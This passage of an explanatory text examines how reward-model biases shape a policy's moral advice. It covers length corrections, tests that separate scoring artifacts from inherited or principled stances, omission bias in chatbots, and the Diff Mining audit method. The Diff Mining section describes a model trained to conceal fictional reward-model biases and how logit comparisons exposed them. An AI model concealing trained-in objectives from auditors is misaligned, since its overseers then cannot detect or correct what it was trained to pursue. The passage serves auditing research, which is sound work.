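Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length regression from Huang and colleagues on five reward models. When they pooled replies to different prompts, the regression cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares replies to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models now tended to score shorter replies higher. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer replies. On general prompts, the quality of the replies chosen by best-of-n fell for two reward models and rose for two. On maths prompts, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

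A review of 30 published corrections found none with enough reported evidence to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. Thirteen were published without any measurement of their effect on a policy's quality. Twelve were reported to improve the policy, but without results for a stated set of other biases. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting.

To fill this gap, they recommend using the original and corrected reward models in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then comparing the resulting replies. The comparison should cover at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat it with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the starting policy can affect the outcome. They should also report how much the correction changed the overall size of the scores, because shrinking every score has the same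 effect as strengthening the KL penalty. If the comparison finds no unwanted changes, that result applies only to the features it measured.

For moral questions, the list should also include hedging, moralizing, refusal and what the replies advise. Correcting for moralizing, for example, might produce a policy that moralizes less but hedges more, or one that agrees with whatever the user was planning to do. Researchers can measure these changes without knowing the right answer to the daughter's question. Judging whether the replies improved is harder, because contested questions have no agreed measure of quality like accuracy on trivia. Researchers would need many people with different moral views to compare the two policies' replies without knowing which policy wrote which, and should report how much those people disagreed as well as which policy's replies they preferred overall.

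## How to tell whether a moral stance came from the reward model

Suppose a developer's annotators mostly preferred replies that advise the daughter to tell her father he is forgiven, but the policy trained on their judgments advises her to tell him the truth in 75% of its replies. There are at least three possible explanations for this mismatch.

The disagreement could be a scoring artifact. Honest replies may sound more confident than comforting ones, and the reward model may favor confidence. The disagreement could also come from a base model, either the policy's or the reward model's. Or the policy may be applying a principle more consistently than the annotators did. Perhaps they rejected lies in nearly every other conversation but allowed them at deathbeds, and the reward model never learned the exception. Hagendorff's argument that honest and harmless models must lean left also attributes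 a stance to consistently applied principles.

Five tests can help separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Scoring artifact | Inheritance | Consistent principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model prefer the stance at equal length and tone? | No, or much less | Yes, if the reward model inherited it | Yes |
| Does the stance grow with optimization? | Yes | No, if only the policy inherited it | Yes |
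| Does it change when the reward model is rebuilt on another base? | Probably not | Yes, if the reward model inherited it | Probably not |
| Does it survive rewording? | Often not | Either | Yes |
| Does the policy apply its stated reason to new cases? | Probably not | Either | Yes |

More than one explanation can be true. For instance, a base model could have learned a principle from its training text, so a stance can be both inherited and consistent. The figures for the daughter's case below are all invented.

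### Matched scores and growth under optimization

The developer starts by writing replies that recommend honesty and replies that recommend comfort, matched for length, confidence and warmth. On average, the reward model scores the replies recommending honesty 0.2 points higher. Among the policy's own replies, which aren't matched, those recommending honesty score 0.75 points higher. Most of that 0.75-point advantage therefore comes from something other than the advice.

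Under the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, the odds of honest advice grow exponentially with the gap in reward. If the policy starts out giving honest advice 40% of the time, a gap of 0.75 raises that share to 59% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 2. A gap of 0.2, the part due to the advice itself, would raise it to only 50% at β = 2. The advice therefore accounts for about 10 points of the 35-point rise at β = 2, and the way honest replies are written accounts for the rest. This assumes that scores vary little among replies that give the same advice.

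If the share had stayed at 40% no matter how strong the optimization was, the policy's starting model would be the likely source. An increase in the share doesn't by itself show that the reward model favors honesty, as the earlier example of hedging and length illustrated.

### Rebuilding on another base

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide a template for the third test in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, and checked whether biases were more similar between models with the same base or between models with the same instruction data.

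The base model mattered more than the instruction data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Even 0.10 is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a single training run per combination isn't enough.

That experiment involved no reward models. To adapt it, the developer would train two reward models on the same preference pairs, one from base A and one from base B, then use each to train one policy from each base. In the daughter's case, the policy from base A recommends honesty 40% of the time before reward training, and the policy from base B 27%. The table shows how often each policy recommends honesty after reward training.

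| | Policy from base A | Policy from base B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from base A | 75% | 62% |
| Reward model from base B | 72% | 59% |

Changing the reward model's base changes the result by only 3 points, so the reward model probably inherited little of its preference from that base. Changing the policy's base makes a difference of 13 points, but that difference was there before reward training. The preference data are the most likely source of the 32 to 35 point rise in all four policies. If the reward models had inherited a strong leaning, as Christian and colleagues (2026) found for agency and communion, the two rows would differ much more.

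### Rewording and omission bias

A language model can seem to favor a moral position when it actually favors a particular answer, such as "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared chatbots with people on realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, a tendency called omission bias. The chatbots showed a stronger omission bias than a representative sample of 285 Americans, and a second study with 474 people replicated the result. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a third study of everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

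404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. On questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. A researcher who asked only the second kind of question, such as whether to stay in an unpleasant job that helps many people, would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

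In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 pairs of questions to detect this. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to end its suffering. The first question asks whether the driver should have the friend kill it. The second asks whether the driver should stop the friend, who is about to kill it. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and someone who wants it left alive should answer the reverse.

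Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also answered "yes" to both most often, at 23%, so a low omission bias doesn't mean a model is consistent. The rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept dilemmas on which language models playing five kinds of moral philosopher disagreed, and the average rate on these was about 30%, versus 17% for a random sample of the full pool.

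Answering "no" twice isn't always a mistake either. The driver might believe he shouldn't order a killing and also shouldn't interfere with his friend's decision. So in both versions of the daughter's test, the lie should be her own. She could ask, "Should I send my father a card saying my brother forgives him?" or "I've sent my father a card saying my brother forgives him. Should I ask the nurse not to read it to him?"

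The developer puts 100 variants of this pair to the policy:

| Send the card? | Stop the nurse? | What the answers favor | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Honesty | 48 |
| No | No | Doing nothing | 27 |
| Yes | No | Comfort | 23 |
| Yes | Yes | Acting | 2 |

The first question alone suggests that the policy favors honesty in 75 cases. In 27 of them, it would also let the nurse read out the lie.

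The developer should also vary details with no moral content, such as the order and labels of any options. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Templates similarly affected reward models' ETHICS scores.

### What comparing base and chat-tuned models can establish

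Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no". The pretrained version didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

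The comparison with Centaur shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases. Something about tuning for chat probably does, as Cheung and colleagues conclude. But the comparison doesn't show that the reward model is responsible. Chat tuning usually also includes instruction tuning, whose example answers alone could teach a model to say "no", particularly if many of them decline requests.

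A bias can also appear after tuning without any reward model. Itzhak and colleagues measured how much models judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable. T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after instruction tuning, which used only example answers. Maier, one of the researchers behind the Llama comparison, told Dolan that asking people to rate replies isn't enough to detect or avoid such biases. That seems right, but the Llama comparison didn't test whether the ratings caused the biases.

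Pretraining may contribute to a bias even if the pretrained model doesn't show it. Most models built on T5 scored positive on the believability measure whichever dataset they were tuned on, while most built on OLMo scored negative. So tuning can bring out a bias whose direction depends on the base model. Pretrained models may also answer moral questions too erratically for a bias to show up.

To find out whether a reward model caused the bias, researchers could apply the yes-or-no scoring test suggested earlier to both versions of each dilemma. They could also measure the policy's bias after instruction tuning and again after preference training. Lee and colleagues didn't examine which stage of training produces omission bias, and left that question for future work.

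### Applying the stated reason to new cases

When prompted, the policy's explanation for its advice is that the father asked a sincere question and deserves a true answer. The developer can check whether this reason predicts the policy's advice in new cases. Some can apply the same reason in a different setting, such as a friend who sincerely asks whether his dog suffered before it died. The developer can also test the original setting without the question, using a dying father who never mentions his son. If the policy still recommends that the daughter volunteer the painful truth, its stated reason doesn't explain its advice.

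Each case needs a separate conversation, because a policy with its earlier explanation in context may repeat it. Stating a principle can also change the answer. When Lee and colleagues had models state a moral principle before answering, the models said "no" to both versions less often on average and gave more consistent answers, but they said "yes" to both more often. Having the models give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased omission bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may be using the later reasoning to rationalize their first answer, which is a good reason to test explanations on new cases before believing them.

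The annotators should judge the same cases, because testing "more consistently than the annotators" requires measuring their consistency too. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Situation | Policy recommends telling the truth | Annotators prefer telling the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere question, nobody dying | 85% | 80% |
| Sincere question from a dying relative | 75% | 40% |
| Dying relative who hasn't asked | 25% | 20% |

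The policy and the annotators differ substantially only on the deathbed question, which supports the explanation that the policy applies the annotators' usual rule where they make an exception. But the earlier tests showed that much of the 75% depends on how honest replies are written and on a preference for doing nothing. The developer could correct those two problems and then check how much of the disagreement remains.

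### Diff Mining

Outsiders usually can't run the tests that need a reward model, because developers often keep theirs private. If they have the language model from before and after fine-tuning, they can try Diff Mining, the method Kocher and colleagues applied to the model trained on fictional reward-model biases. It compares the two versions' logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token:

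$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here v is a token and x is the text before it. With typical settings, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, then counts how often each token makes the list. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the logit of "cake" even in an unrelated passage.

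The calculation is closely related to the implicit reward. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant for each context, so at any one position the logit differences rank tokens in the same order as the log-ratio between the two models. Christian and colleagues (2026) gave less weight to tokens that neither model would produce. Diff Mining keeps them and relies on counting across many contexts to filter out the noise.

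In the model trained on the 52 fictional biases, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Several forms of "AI" ranked near the top, which points to the theme the biases share. The method found these tokens without asking the model any questions, even though the model had been trained to conceal the biases. Color words appeared when the method used Spanish and multilingual text, but not when it used ordinary web text.

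But the tokens reveal subjects much better than positions. "Kotlin" made the list because the documents described a reward-model bias against one feature of Kotlin code, but an auditor couldn't learn that from the token alone. If "honesty" appeared after training on moral advice, the policy might have become more honest or might just discuss honesty more. Kocher and colleagues could also match tokens to a known list of biases, whereas an auditor would have to guess what "aluminum" and "calcium" had in common. In another model, the tokens in one group were almost all fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents and were unrelated to the aim of the training.

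The basic method requires both versions to use the same tokenizer, and its results depend on the choice of text. A change in advice about deathbeds might not show up on ordinary web pages, so an auditor should include conversations about moral problems. The comparison also covers everything that happened between the two versions, so to isolate the reward model's influence, the auditor would need the versions saved just before and just after reward training. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

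### The cause of a stance and its justification

Even if the tests had shown that the policy recommends honesty only because honest replies sound more confident, it could still be right that the daughter should tell her father the truth. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a view merely because of where it came from.

The origin does affect how much to trust the policy's answer. If comforting replies had sounded more confident, the same training would have produced a policy that recommended comfort. The daughter therefore shouldn't treat the chatbot's preference for honesty as evidence that honesty is right. She can still consider the reason it gives, that her father asked sincerely, because the strength of that reason doesn't depend on how the chatbot was trained to give it.

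A reward model can faithfully learn a stance that is wrong. If the annotators share a prejudice, the reward model could learn it so well that it scores prejudiced answers higher even when length and tone are equal, whichever base model it starts from. The policy could then express the prejudice under every rewording and apply it to new cases, so all five results would look like those of a consistent principle.

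Consistency doesn't settle the deathbed question either. The reward model may have missed the annotators' exception because few of its training pairs involved a dying relative. Even if that is the cause, the policy may have either avoided an inconsistency in the annotators' views or lost a distinction they were right to make. Deciding which requires an argument about whether a dying man's question calls for a different answer.
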